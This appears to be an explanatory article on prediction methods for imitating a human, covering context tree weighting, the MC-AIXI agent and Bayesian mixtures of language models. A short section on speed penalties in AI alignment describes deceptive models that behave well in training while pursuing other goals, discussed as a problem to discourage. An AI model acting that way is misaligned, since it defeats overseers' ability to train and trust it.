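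This is useful for a supervisor who applies a fixed rule to a complicated stream of reports, but it doesn't cover one who sends back reports partly at random. Voitovych and colleagues prove that when no rule in the class fits the labels, learning from samples of whole sequences alone can be impossible, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Samples of how the current sequence might continue would get around this problem, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, they are infeasible to draw from their universal distribution. An imitator that used the distribution to model the person directly would need to draw such samples.

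### Speed penalties in AI alignment

Some writers on AI alignment have proposed a bias toward fast programs for a different purpose, to discourage deceptive models, meaning models that behave well during training only because they are pursuing some other goal. Such a model would have to spend time working out whether it is still in training, so a penalty on running time might favor an honest model that skips this step. The main objection is that the fastest way to handle many varied tasks may be to search for a new model for each task. The fastest search may find simple models rather than the fastest ones, and these could be deceptive.

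## How does context tree weighting average over all small Markov models at once?

Speed priors take so long to compute because they keep every program in the mixture. Context tree weighting (CTW) includes only models that predict each symbol from the last few symbols. It computes the Bayes mixture over these models exactly, with little computation per symbol. According to TU Eindhoven's *Context-Tree Weighting Project*, the method dates from May 1992, when Yuri Shtarkov visited Frans Willems and Tjalling Tjalkens in Eindhoven. They wanted to compress data, which is closely related to prediction because arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor whose output is less than two bits longer than the predictor's total log loss.

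### Context trees

An ordinary Markov model of order D predicts the next symbol from the last D symbols. If the symbols are binary, it needs a separate probability for each of 2ᴰ contexts, or about a million when D is 20. A variable-order Markov model avoids most of these by using older symbols only where they change the prediction, and a context tree specifies how many symbols to use in each case.

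Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, give an example that could describe the supervisor who reviews reports. Let 1 mean that the supervisor sends a report back and 0 that the supervisor approves it. After a 1, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.1. After a 0, the probability of a 1 also depends on the symbol before that 0. It is 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. The tree branches at its root on the most recent symbol, and the branch for 0 splits again on the symbol before, giving three leaves, each with its own probability of a 1. Such a tree can need far fewer probabilities than a full Markov model. Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian context trees*, describe a model with three possible symbols and a memory of up to five, whose 13 leaves need 26 probabilities where a full Markov model would need 486.

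Usually nobody knows the right tree in advance, and there are too many to try one by one. A binary tree of depth at most D is either a root alone or a root with two subtrees of depth at most D − 1, so the number of trees is one more than the square of the number for the previous depth. This gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for depths 0 to 5, and about 2×10⁴⁵ for depth 8.

### The estimate at each leaf

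The probabilities at the leaves are also unknown. CTW estimates each of them with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which is itself a Bayes mixture. It averages over every possible probability θ of a 1, with a prior density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). After a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability of another 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

The estimate starts at 1/2, and a single 1 raises it to 3/4. Multiplying the estimates from each step gives the KT probability of the whole string, which depends only on the counts a and b, not on the order of the symbols.

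On any string of n symbols, the KT estimator loses at most ½·log₂ n + 1 bits more than the best fixed θ. A uniform prior on θ gives the estimator from the diagonal argument, which adds 1 to the count instead of ½. Willems and colleagues note that no bound of ½·log₂ n plus a constant holds for that estimator. For example, on a thousand zeros in a row it loses about 10 bits, while the KT estimator loses 5.8.

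### The weighting recursion

CTW keeps counts for every context of up to D symbols. For a context s, let P_KT(s) be the KT probability of the symbols that followed s in the data. CTW then computes a weighted probability P_w for each context, starting with the longest contexts and working back to the root:

P_w(s) = P_KT(s) if s has length D,

P_w(s) = ½·P_KT(s) + ½·P_w(0s)·P_w(1s) if s is shorter.

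Here 0s and 1s are the two contexts that reach one symbol further back than s. The value at the root is the probability that CTW gives to the whole sequence. It equals a full Bayes mixture over all trees of depth at most D, for the following reasons:

1. A tree sorts the symbols in the data by leaf, so the probability it gives to the sequence is the product of the KT probabilities at its leaves.
2. At a node just above the maximum depth, the tree can either stop or split once more. The recursion averages these two options with weight ½ each.
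3. At a node one level higher, the value of P_w for each child is already a weighted sum over all the subtrees that could grow from that child. Multiplying the two sums gives one term for every pair of subtrees, and each pair is a different way to continue the tree.
4. Adding the option to stop at this node completes the list. Repeating the argument up to the root covers every tree exactly once.

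The third step is where CTW saves its time. Two sums of 677 terms have 458,329 pairwise products, but one multiplication gives their total.

The factors of ½ give each tree a prior weight equal to the probability of growing it by tossing a fair coin at every node above depth D to decide whether to stop or split. A tree that needs Γ tosses has prior weight 2 to the power −Γ. For a tree with L leaves, Γ is L − 1 plus the number of leaves above depth D, so it is at most 2L − 1. If D is 2, the root alone has weight 1/2, and the other four trees have weight 1/8 each. If D is 3, the supervisor's tree needs five tosses and has weight 1/32.

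This prior penalizes larger trees, but leaves at the maximum depth D need no coin toss, so when D is 2, the four-leaf tree of depth 2 has the same weight as the two-leaf tree. Willems and colleagues also consider giving all trees equal weight. With a maximum depth of 8, that would add about 150 bits of regret for every tree, even the root alone, for which the coin-toss prior adds one bit.

### A worked example

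Take the sequence 01010101, preceded by a 1, and let D be 1. There are only two trees: the root alone, which ignores the past, and the tree that looks at the previous symbol. The counts are:

| Context | Zeros that followed | Ones that followed | KT probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root (any past) | 4 | 4 | 35/32768 ≈ 0.0011 |
| Previous symbol 0 | 0 | 4 | 35/128 ≈ 0.273 |
| Previous symbol 1 | 4 | 0 | 35/128 ≈ 0.273 |

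The tree with one symbol of context gives the sequence a probability of (35/128)² ≈ 0.0748. Averaging this with the root's 0.0011 gives 0.0379. CTW's log loss on the sequence is therefore 4.72 bits, compared with 8 bits for a fair-coin model.

The larger tree contributes 98.6% of the mixture's probability, so its posterior weight is 0.986. It gives the next symbol a 0.9 probability of being 0, and the root alone gives it 0.5, so CTW's weighted average is 0.894.

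### The regret bound

Willems and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every binary sequence, every tree of depth at most D and every choice of probabilities at its leaves. Dominance limits the cost of not knowing the tree to Γ bits. Not knowing the probabilities costs at most ½·log₂ n + 1 bits at each leaf, where n is the number of symbols that reach the leaf. For a sequence of T symbols, the total is largest when the symbols are spread evenly over the L leaves. Once T is at least L, this gives

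regret ≤ Γ + L·(½·log₂(T/L) + 1).

For a tree with 100 leaves and a million symbols, Γ is at most 199 and the second term is about 764, so the regret is at most about 963 bits, or less than a thousandth of a bit per symbol. Compressing the sequence with arithmetic coding adds at most two bits. If the supervisor's record has 100 decisions, the regret against the three-leaf tree is at most about 16 bits.

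The regret bound for context tree weighting grows by half a bit per leaf each time the amount of data doubles, because more data allow the best probability at each leaf to be specified more precisely. The bound for Solomonoff's M stays fixed. *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (Kontoyiannis, 2023) uses a theorem by Jorma Rissanen to show that the growth is essentially unavoidable. For any predictor and any fixed tree, the average regret grows at nearly this rate for all leaf probabilities outside a set whose volume shrinks to zero. The theorem also applies to normalized M, because it doesn't require the predictor to be computable. This is consistent with M's fixed bound, which covers only probabilities that a program can compute, because most real numbers are not computable.

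### Time and memory

A new symbol changes the counts only for the contexts that came just before it, one for each length from 0 to D. CTW therefore updates D + 1 nodes per symbol, or 21 if D is 20. To find the probability that the next symbol is 0, it computes what the root's value would be after a 0 and divides that by the current value. Each symbol adds at most D + 1 nodes to memory, and the whole tree never has more than 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, or about two million for D = 20.

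For the supervisor's 100 decisions, CTW with depth 20 makes 2,100 node updates, compared with about 6×10⁴⁵ steps for the speed prior S_Fast. Much deeper trees are practical because the time grows in proportion to the depth D. Kontoyiannis and colleagues used memory lengths of up to 1,500 to analyze a recording of 3.9 million bits from a neuron in a monkey's brain.

### Text, unlimited depth and changing habits

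The recursion also works for larger alphabets if each node has one child per symbol, but estimating the probabilities at each leaf can then add much more regret. With the 256 possible values of a byte, each leaf has 255 free probabilities to estimate. If 1,000 symbols reach a leaf, the bound on its regret is about 1,280 bits, or more than one bit per symbol.

Researchers at TU Eindhoven avoided much of this overhead by splitting each character into a series of binary decisions, one per bit, while letting the trees branch only between whole characters. If the letter q is always followed by u, only eight binary decisions come up in that context, and after 1,000 occurrences their combined bound is about 48 bits. A simpler method is to treat the text as one stream of bits, as *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) does when it uses CTW to score text. Each byte of context then takes up eight levels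 of the tree, so the paper's tree of depth 20 covers only two and a half bytes.

D does not have to be fixed in advance either. Willems (1998), in *The context-tree weighting method: extensions*, removed the limit on depth while storing at most 2T − 1 records for T symbols. This version also has a guarantee for sources outside the class of finite trees. If the source is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics don't change over time and one long sequence reveals them all, then as the sequence grows, the average loss per symbol approaches the lowest any predictor could achieve. The guarantee doesn't bound how much data this takes.

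Ordinary CTW competes with the best single tree for the whole sequence. But a short context may predict better early on, because its counts fill up faster, and a longer one may do better later. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, replaced the average at each node with a mixture over sequences of choices, so the best option can change over time. The cost of following any sequence of choices among N models over n symbols is at most

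(number of switches + 1)·(log₂ N + log₂ n) bits.

With two models and 1,000 symbols, this is about 22 bits with one switch. Without a switch, it is about 11 bits, compared with one bit for plain averaging. The modified algorithm needs at most a constant factor more time and memory than CTW. Veness and colleagues report that it consistently improves on CTW on the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of files for testing compressors.

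Switching between context lengths helps only partly if the supervisor becomes stricter after a complaint, because the old counts remain. Willems studied this problem for sources without memory whose probability of producing a 1 occasionally jumps. One of his methods, which TU Eindhoven describes, uses about log₂ T extra bits per jump for a sequence of T symbols, or about 10 bits per jump for 1,000 symbols.

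### Finding the most probable trees

Prediction requires only the average over trees, but someone studying a person's habits may want to know which trees have the most weight. Kontoyiannis and colleagues developed the Bayesian Context Trees framework for this. It allows alphabets of any size and replaces the fair coin with one that stops the tree with probability β. Larger values of β favor smaller trees, and with m possible symbols they recommend β = 1 − 2^(−m+1), which is 1/2 for binary data.

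To find the most probable tree, the algorithm runs the same recursion but keeps the larger of the two terms at each node instead of adding them. It then works down from the root and cuts off the branches below every node where stopping gave the larger value. A version called k-BCT finds the k most probable trees by keeping the k best options at each node. The number of combinations to compare grows roughly as kᵐ in a simple implementation, so k has to stay small. The exact posterior weight of any single tree is its prior weight multiplied by the KT probabilities at its leaves and divided by P_w at the root.

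Kontoyiannis and colleagues tested the method on data simulated from their 13-leaf model. With a maximum depth of 10, there were more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ possible trees. After 1,000 symbols, the true tree ranked fourth, with a posterior weight of 0.02, and the most probable tree was a smaller version of it with a weight of 0.27. After 10,000 symbols, the true tree was the most probable, with a weight of 0.39.

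The tree can be much less certain when the data come from a living creature. Kontoyiannis and colleagues also analyzed the song of a wood pewee, a small bird, recorded as 1,327 phrases of three types. One four-phrase pattern makes up just over 80% of the song, yet the most probable tree had a posterior weight of only 0.12, and the top five together about 0.20. A random search visited 274,721 different trees, which together held 61% of the weight. An imitator that used only the most probable tree would ignore 88% of the posterior weight, which is a good reason to average.

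Kontoyiannis proves that if the data come from an ergodic source whose tree is in the class, then with probability one the predictions converge to the true probabilities and the posterior weight of the smallest correct tree approaches 1. Uncertainty about the probabilities at the leaves shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. These results assume realizability, and nobody knows whether any tree of the chosen depth is correct for a person.

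Recent work has mainly broadened the choice of priors and the kinds of data. Paulichen and Freguglia (2026), in *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors*, show that the recursion still works if each possible leaf has its own weight and a tree's prior is proportional to the product of its leaves' weights. For example, a user can keep a model of writing from looking back past the end of a sentence by giving weight zero to every context that continues beyond an end-of-sentence mark, which rules out every tree that uses such a context. The method also lets a user compare two priors by computing exactly how well each predicted the same data. Freguglia and Paulichen (2026), in *bacontrees*, provide software for building such models, and *Soft Bayesian Context Tree Models for Real-Valued Time Series* (2026) extends context trees from discrete symbols to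 real-valued measurements.

### How the guarantee compares with Solomonoff's

CTW retains dominance and a regret bound relative to every tree in its class, on every sequence. It computes its mixture exactly, so its only approximation error is rounding. It still fails on its own diagonal sequence, but the regret bound implies that no tree with few leaves can do much better there.

CTW loses the ability to compete with short programs that are not small trees. Suppose the supervisor approves 19 reports, sends back the twentieth, and repeats this forever. A program can predict this perfectly with just a counter, but a context tree needs 20 leaves and a depth of 19. With a maximum depth of 10, all positions after ten or more approvals in a row have the same context, and only one in ten of them precedes a rejection. Even the best tree of that depth loses about 4.7 bits in every cycle of 20 reports,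 and more data does not reduce this loss.

A tree also has to split on the most recent symbol first. If the supervisor usually repeats the decision made ten reports ago, a tree needs all 1,024 contexts of length 10 to express this, because the nine decisions in between can take any values. For a decision made 20 reports ago, it needs about a million contexts. Researchers at TU Eindhoven extended the recursion to four classes of more complex structures, but each extension covers only the sources in its own class.

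Hidden states cause a similar problem. The supervisor might be in a strict mood for a few weeks and then in a lenient one. The number of rejections among the last 20 reports would be a good clue to the current mood, and it has only 21 possible values. A context tree can't use this number directly. It has to treat each of about a million patterns of 20 decisions separately, and most of them would never occur in a record of ordinary length. Messias and Whiteson's *Dynamic-Depth Context Tree Weighting*, which studies agents that can observe only part of their environment, reports that methods for learning variable-order Markov models need a lot of memory and have trouble when sensor noise makes different histories look alike. Their variant limits the size of the tree but not its depth.

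An imitator's contexts would also have to include what the person saw, which uses up depth even faster. If 15 yes-or-no features describe each report, a report and its decision take up 16 symbols, so a tree of depth 48 covers only the current report and the two before it.

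## What did the Monte Carlo AIXI approximation achieve?

Context tree weighting only predicts, but in 2010 a group of researchers built it into an agent that learned small games and mazes without being told the rules. They presented it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses Solomonoff prediction to estimate what it will observe and how much reward it will receive after each possible action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of future steps.

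*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) replaced each half of AIXI with an algorithm that a computer can run. The resulting agent predicts its environment with context trees and plans by searching randomly through simulated futures. It is called MC-AIXI-CTW, or MC-AIXI for short.

### Predicting with one tree per bit

In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. MC-AIXI encodes all of these as bits.

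The context trees predict only the percept bits. The agent adds its action bits to the history, where they serve as context, but leaves them out of the counts because it doesn't need to predict its own choices. The weighting recursion then gives an exact Bayes mixture of environment models whose predictions depend on the agent's actions.

A single tree for all percept bits might mix the statistics of different bits, such as the last bit of an observation and the first bit of a reward, when they follow the same recent bits. The factored version avoids this by giving each bit of the percept its own tree. If the first tree uses the previous D bits as context, the i-th uses the previous D + i − 1, so every tree's context covers the same D bits of earlier history plus the bits that come before its own in the current percept. Multiplying the trees' predictions gives an exact mixture over all combinations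 of trees. A percept of nine bits with D = 96 requires 909 node updates, however long the agent has been running.

If trees of this depth can express the environment, the total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in environments that have limited memory and allow recovery from every mistake. They concede that this argument is not completely rigorous, because the theorem behind it covers a countable set of models, while the estimator at each leaf averages over a continuum of probabilities.

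### Planning with simulated futures

Exact planning has to consider every sequence of actions and percepts. One test domain is a 4×4 grid with four actions and two possible percepts, so looking 12 steps ahead means considering 8¹², or about 69 billion, futures. MC-AIXI instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures, using a search method called ρUCT. ρUCT extends UCT, a search algorithm that had worked well in computer Go, to environments whose behavior may depend on the whole history.

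One cycle of the agent runs as follows:

1. A percept arrives, and the agent updates the context tree for each of its bits.
2. The agent begins a simulated future. In a situation that the search has visited before, it first tries any untried action. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest sum of two terms: its average simulated reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and C·√(log T/Tₐ). Here T is the number of visits to the situation, Tₐ is the number of times the search tried the action there, and C sets how much the search favors rarely tried actions.
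3. It draws the next percept from the context trees, bit by bit, and updates the trees as if the percept had really occurred.
4. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the agent adds it to the search tree and chooses random actions for the remaining steps.
5. It includes the total reward in the averages for the situations along the path and reverses the temporary updates to the context trees.
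6. After many simulations, it takes the action with the highest average. During learning it sometimes takes a random action instead.

As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that exact planning would give under the same model. Because the trees are updated on simulated percepts in step 3, the search can also find that gathering information is worthwhile.

In the Tiger domain, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. Listening loses one point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door on the opposite side has an expected reward of 0.85·10 − 0.15·100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, it is about +6.7. If the game resets after each opening, listening until one side has two more reports than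 the other, then opening the opposite door, earns about 1.08 points per cycle. MC-AIXI averaged 1.12 in its evaluation, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Results on eight small domains

Each agent first learned while sometimes exploring at random. Veness and colleagues then switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table lists the resources MC-AIXI used to reach optimal or nearly optimal play. The third column converts the depth from bits into cycles, because a 96-bit history covers more cycles when each cycle takes fewer bits.

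| Domain | Context depth (bits) | Past cycles covered | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 32 | 11 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 9 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 9 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 7 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 96 | 24 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 3 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
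| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against the opponent's strategy is 1/18, or about 0.056. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best response is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then win the next round with paper. This earns 0.25 per cycle, and MC-AIXI scored the same. The slowest domain, Extended Tiger, took 12.6 seconds per move on a workstation of the time.

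The comparison agents were U-Tree, which uses statistical tests to decide which parts of the history matter for reward, and Active-LZ, which bases its predictions on Lempel–Ziv compression. MC-AIXI matched or beat both in every comparison Veness and colleagues ran. U-Tree was often competitive, but its tests were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take up to two days. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. An earlier version of MC-AIXI with a single context tree, described in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), played biased rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, whereas Active-LZ was still suboptimal after 100 million.

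Veness and colleagues also tested how much of the agent's performance came from the search rather than the model. They replaced ρUCT with a planner that simulates random futures after each possible first action and compares the averages, without building a search tree. With the same number of simulations, this planner scored within 0.03 of MC-AIXI in six of the eight domains. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors, and from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. In most of these domains, learning an accurate model apparently mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

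### Where the context trees fell short

The ninth domain, a version of Pacman, was much larger, with about 10⁶⁰ states. The agent did not know the maze's layout and received only 16 bits of information about nearby walls, food and ghosts. Nobody knows the best possible score. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and its score kept improving with more experience and more search. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

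The short context may explain some of this. A cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles. In an empty corridor, the last few observations may all be the same and not show where the agent came from. The search also looked only four steps ahead, so the trees were not necessarily the cause.

The agent showed a different weakness in tic-tac-toe, where it needed half a million cycles even though its opponent moved at random. Veness and colleagues report that its main difficulty was learning not to make illegal moves. A move's legality depends on one square of the board, but a context tree can use that square only after branching on every more recent bit. They also judged that environments needing large trees would require a prohibitive amount of experience, and that the agent could not realistically handle images or audio.

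### Later approximations

Veness and colleagues proposed enlarging the model class by replacing the most recent bits with a list of yes-or-no questions about the history. The weighting recursion still works. For the supervisor who reviews reports, one question could be whether the supervisor sent back more than five of the last 20, which would capture a strict or lenient mood without a million contexts. But someone has to think of the right questions in advance.

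Another option is to use a different kind of learned model altogether, such as a neural network. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyzes what happens when an agent plans with any approximation of a Bayes mixture. Suppose the approximation loses η more bits per episode than the exact mixture on its training data, and let w be the prior weight of the actual environment. The total squared prediction error is then at most

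2 ln 2 · (log₂(1/w) + κ·η/w).

κ is the largest factor by which the planner makes any combination of history and action more common than it was in training. With w = 1/1024 and η = 0.01, the term κ·η/w is about 10 if the planner behaves as in training, but about 1,000 if it makes some combination 100 times as common. Suwandi proves that the error reaches this order in some environments. Planning makes large values of κ more likely, because it favors actions whose rewards the model overestimates, and the model is least reliable where it has little data.

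Other work removes the search. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict both the environment and its own future actions, and uses these predictions to estimate the value of each action. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove the environment model as well. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually comes as close as desired to the best possible, if the class of hypotheses it considers contains the true distribution of its own future rewards. That condition is hard to meet because those rewards depend on AIQI's own predictions. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that lets agents make predictions about themselves, so the theorem doesn't automatically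 cover a practical version.

Kim and Lee built a version with context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. Their version needs no simulations, but they ran it for 100,000 cycles, ten times as long as MC-AIXI. The gain so far is therefore mainly theoretical, and the domains are no larger than those used in 2010. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical.

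### What carries over to imitation

An imitator needs only the predictive half of MC-AIXI, without rewards or planning. It reverses the roles of the bits, predicting the demonstrator's actions with one tree for each action bit and using the observations only as context. The regret bound for context tree weighting applies to the action bits whatever the observations are.

Imitating a demonstrator would also take much less computation per step than planning. In Pacman, an action has two bits, so learning from one of the demonstrator's actions would take 195 node updates with a context tree of depth 96. Choosing one move with 500 four-step simulations takes about five million updates, which the agent then has to reverse.

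A planning agent also has to find out what its untried actions do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a badly chosen universal prior can keep even AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that adding exploration can help. While an imitator watches a demonstrator, it sees the actions it has to learn without needing to experiment.

The 2010 experiments came closest to imitation in a preliminary attempt to improve the search. Veness and colleagues trained a predictor based on context tree weighting on the actions that ρUCT chose, then used its predictions in place of random actions in step 4. This clearly improved the agent's performance in the cheese maze. However, the predictor was imitating a search program with four possible actions, and the researchers measured success by reward rather than by how closely the predicted probabilities matched the program's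 choices.

The same caution applies to the other scores. An agent can earn the maximum reward with inaccurate probabilities as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas an imitator that samples its actions needs accurate probabilities. None of the experiments involved imitating a human. They used at most nine actions and 96 bits of context, or twelve characters of plain text.

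## What is guaranteed when trained predictors are mixed?

The context trees in MC-AIXI had to learn everything from one sequence. An imitator can instead use a finite list of already trained models, such as language models, as its model class. Each predictor in the mixture is called an expert. For example, a company could take 1,000 models, each trained on the decisions of a different supervisor, and mix them to predict the decisions of a newly hired supervisor. The mixture will predict nearly as well as the best of the 1,000, whatever the new supervisor does.

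### The aggregating algorithm

In 1990, Vovk introduced the aggregating algorithm, a general method for mixing experts. As *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* (2017) describes it, the user chooses a prior weight wᵢ for each expert i and a learning rate η, which controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. After each symbol, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η·ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the expert's loss on that symbol, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

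The guarantee depends on a property of the loss function called mixability. A loss is η-mixable if, for any weights and any predictions by the experts, there is a single prediction whose loss ℓ satisfies

exp(−η·ℓ) ≥ the weighted average of exp(−η·ℓᵢ),

whichever symbol occurs. The algorithm makes this prediction at every step, and its regret is bounded for the following reasons:

1. Let Lᵢ be expert i's total loss so far, and let W be the sum of wᵢ·exp(−η·Lᵢ) over all experts. W starts at 1. The weighted average at each step equals the new value of W divided by the old one.
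2. By mixability, the algorithm's loss at that step is at most −(1/η)·ln(new W/old W). Adding up all the steps gives a total loss of at most −(1/η)·ln W.
3. W is at least as large as any one of its terms, wᵢ·exp(−η·Lᵢ). The total loss is therefore at most Lᵢ + (1/η)·ln(1/wᵢ).

With N experts of equal weight, the regret against the best of them is at most (ln N)/η on every sequence, whatever its length or source.

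Log loss measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, is mixable with η = 1. Here exp(−ℓᵢ) is the probability that expert i gave to the symbol that occurred. The weighted average of these probabilities is the Bayes mixture's prediction, so the condition holds with equality. The weight update also becomes Bayes' rule. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) credits Vovk with showing that the aggregating algorithm reduces to Bayesian updating for log loss.

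The bound for log loss is ln N nats, or log₂ N bits, where N is the number of models. With 1,000 trained models, it is 9.97 bits for the whole sequence, and another 1,000 models would add only one bit. The bound doesn't depend on the size of each model.

Some other losses have similar bounds. According to *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023), squared error is mixable with η = 2 when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the regret against 1,000 experts is at most 3.45. Absolute error is not mixable. For bounded losses in general, *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a regret bound that grows with the number of steps T, on the order of √(T·ln N) for N experts.

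### When the best expert changes

Suppose someone writes 100 words to a friend and then 100 words of a contract. Model A gives each word a probability of 1/2 in the first half and 1/4 in the second. Model B does the reverse. Either model alone loses 300 bits, and so does their Bayes mixture. Using A for the first half and B for the second would lose only 200 bits. The mixture can't switch like this because A has 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as B after 100 words, and B needs the whole second half to catch up. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) calls this slow reaction the catch-up phenomenon.

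Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, published in 1998, solves this with one extra step. After each Bayesian update, it takes a fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all N experts. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) explains that this amounts to a prior over sequences of experts. At each step, the best expert stays the same with probability 1 − α, and otherwise the method draws one at random from the whole list. Fixed share is therefore a Bayes mixture over all such sequences, and dominance gives its regret against any sequence with m switches over T symbols:

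regret ≤ log₂ N + m·log₂(N/α) + (T − 1 − m)·log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits.

The terms are the bits added by naming the first expert, by switching and by not switching. The bound is lowest when α = m/(T − 1), which is 1/199 in the example. The regret is then at most 11.1 bits, so the total loss is at most 211.1 bits instead of 300. Model B always has at least 1/398 of the weight, so it overtakes A within about nine words of the change. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 symbols and ten switches, the bound is about 224 bits.

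One drawback is that someone has to choose α without knowing how often the best expert will change. The switch distribution avoids this with a different prior. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* describes this prior as falling geometrically with the number of segments, giving each switch after t symbols a probability of 1/(t(t + 1)), and treating every expert as equally likely in each segment. If each additional segment halves the prior, the regret in the example is at most 17.3 bits, of which 13.3 come from the prior on the time of the switch.

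This is more than the fixed-share bound with the best α, but it doesn't grow after the last switch. If the writer continued the contract for another million words, the switch distribution's bound would still be 17.3 bits, whereas the fixed-share bound with α = 1/199 would rise by about 7,300 bits. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) proves that the switch distribution is never much worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging. With the prior used here, it is at most one bit worse on any sequence.

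Switching between forecasters may gain little on real data. Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, tested eight standard forecasters on three records of electricity demand or load and one of share prices, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Compared with the best single forecaster, the best sequence with up to three switches reduced the loss by at most 0.0014 per step. On an artificial sequence with built-in changes, it reduced the loss by 0.284 per step. Larger reductions on the real data required thousands of switches. None of these records was text, where a change of topic might favor a different model for much longer.

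### Running the mixture on language models

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and models often divide text differently. If one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "happy", averaging their next-token probabilities makes no sense. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) recommends mapping each model to a common set of symbols, such as bytes. The probability of a string of bytes is then the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives an exact conversion for a widely used type of tokenizer and warns that other ways of matching vocabularies may distort the predictions.

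At least one expert with positive weight must also give the next symbol a nonzero probability, or the mixture's loss becomes infinite. Reserving a minimum probability for every symbol prevents this, but it can increase the loss substantially when the vocabulary is large. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a text compressor with 49,152 possible tokens. When the compressor divided the total probability into 65,536 units and gave each token at least one, the minimum took 75% of the probability and added about two bits per token. With 16.8 million units, it added only about 0.004 bits per token.

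Most of the computation goes into running the models. Computing the mixture's prediction takes one forward pass (one run of the network) for each of the N models at every symbol. Sampling from the mixture can take less computation. In *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw one model at random according to fixed weights and let it generate the next token. The token has exactly the same distribution as one drawn from the full average, and in their tests this method was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast. Updating the weights still requires every model to score what the person wrote, but each model can score a whole passage in one pass.

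### Experiments with language models

In *HDEE*, Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025) mixed three small language models by Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. The models shared a vocabulary and specialized in different kinds of text. They compared three versions of the mixture, each with different sizes or training times for two of the models. In the larger experiment, all three versions had a perplexity of 41.9 on Wikipedia articles about history, where perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits per token. The model trained on Wikipedia was the same in every version, and it received nearly all the weight.

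Tacconelli's compressor shows how quickly this can happen. It mixes a language model of 135 million parameters with an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short token sequences in the document so far. The language model's weight rose from 85% to almost 100% within a few dozen tokens, so the mixing contributed nothing measurable. A separate rule, which used the n-gram model's prediction alone whenever that model was confident, reduced the loss on a megabyte of Wikipedia from 1.285 to 0.897 bits per byte. Tacconelli, who works independently, made these measurements himself.

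An n-gram model also added little in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), which studies text prediction for people who have difficulty speaking. Once the language model had trained on similar text, the n-gram model received 3% to 4% of the weight, and the perplexity per character was 2.10 with or without it.

Balsubramani ran four language models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 50,000 tokens of text. An adaptive weighting method finished within 13.9 nats of the best model. This doesn't contradict the bound of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which applies to averaging the models' probabilities. Balsubramani averaged their losses, and the average of the losses is never lower than the loss of the averaged probabilities.

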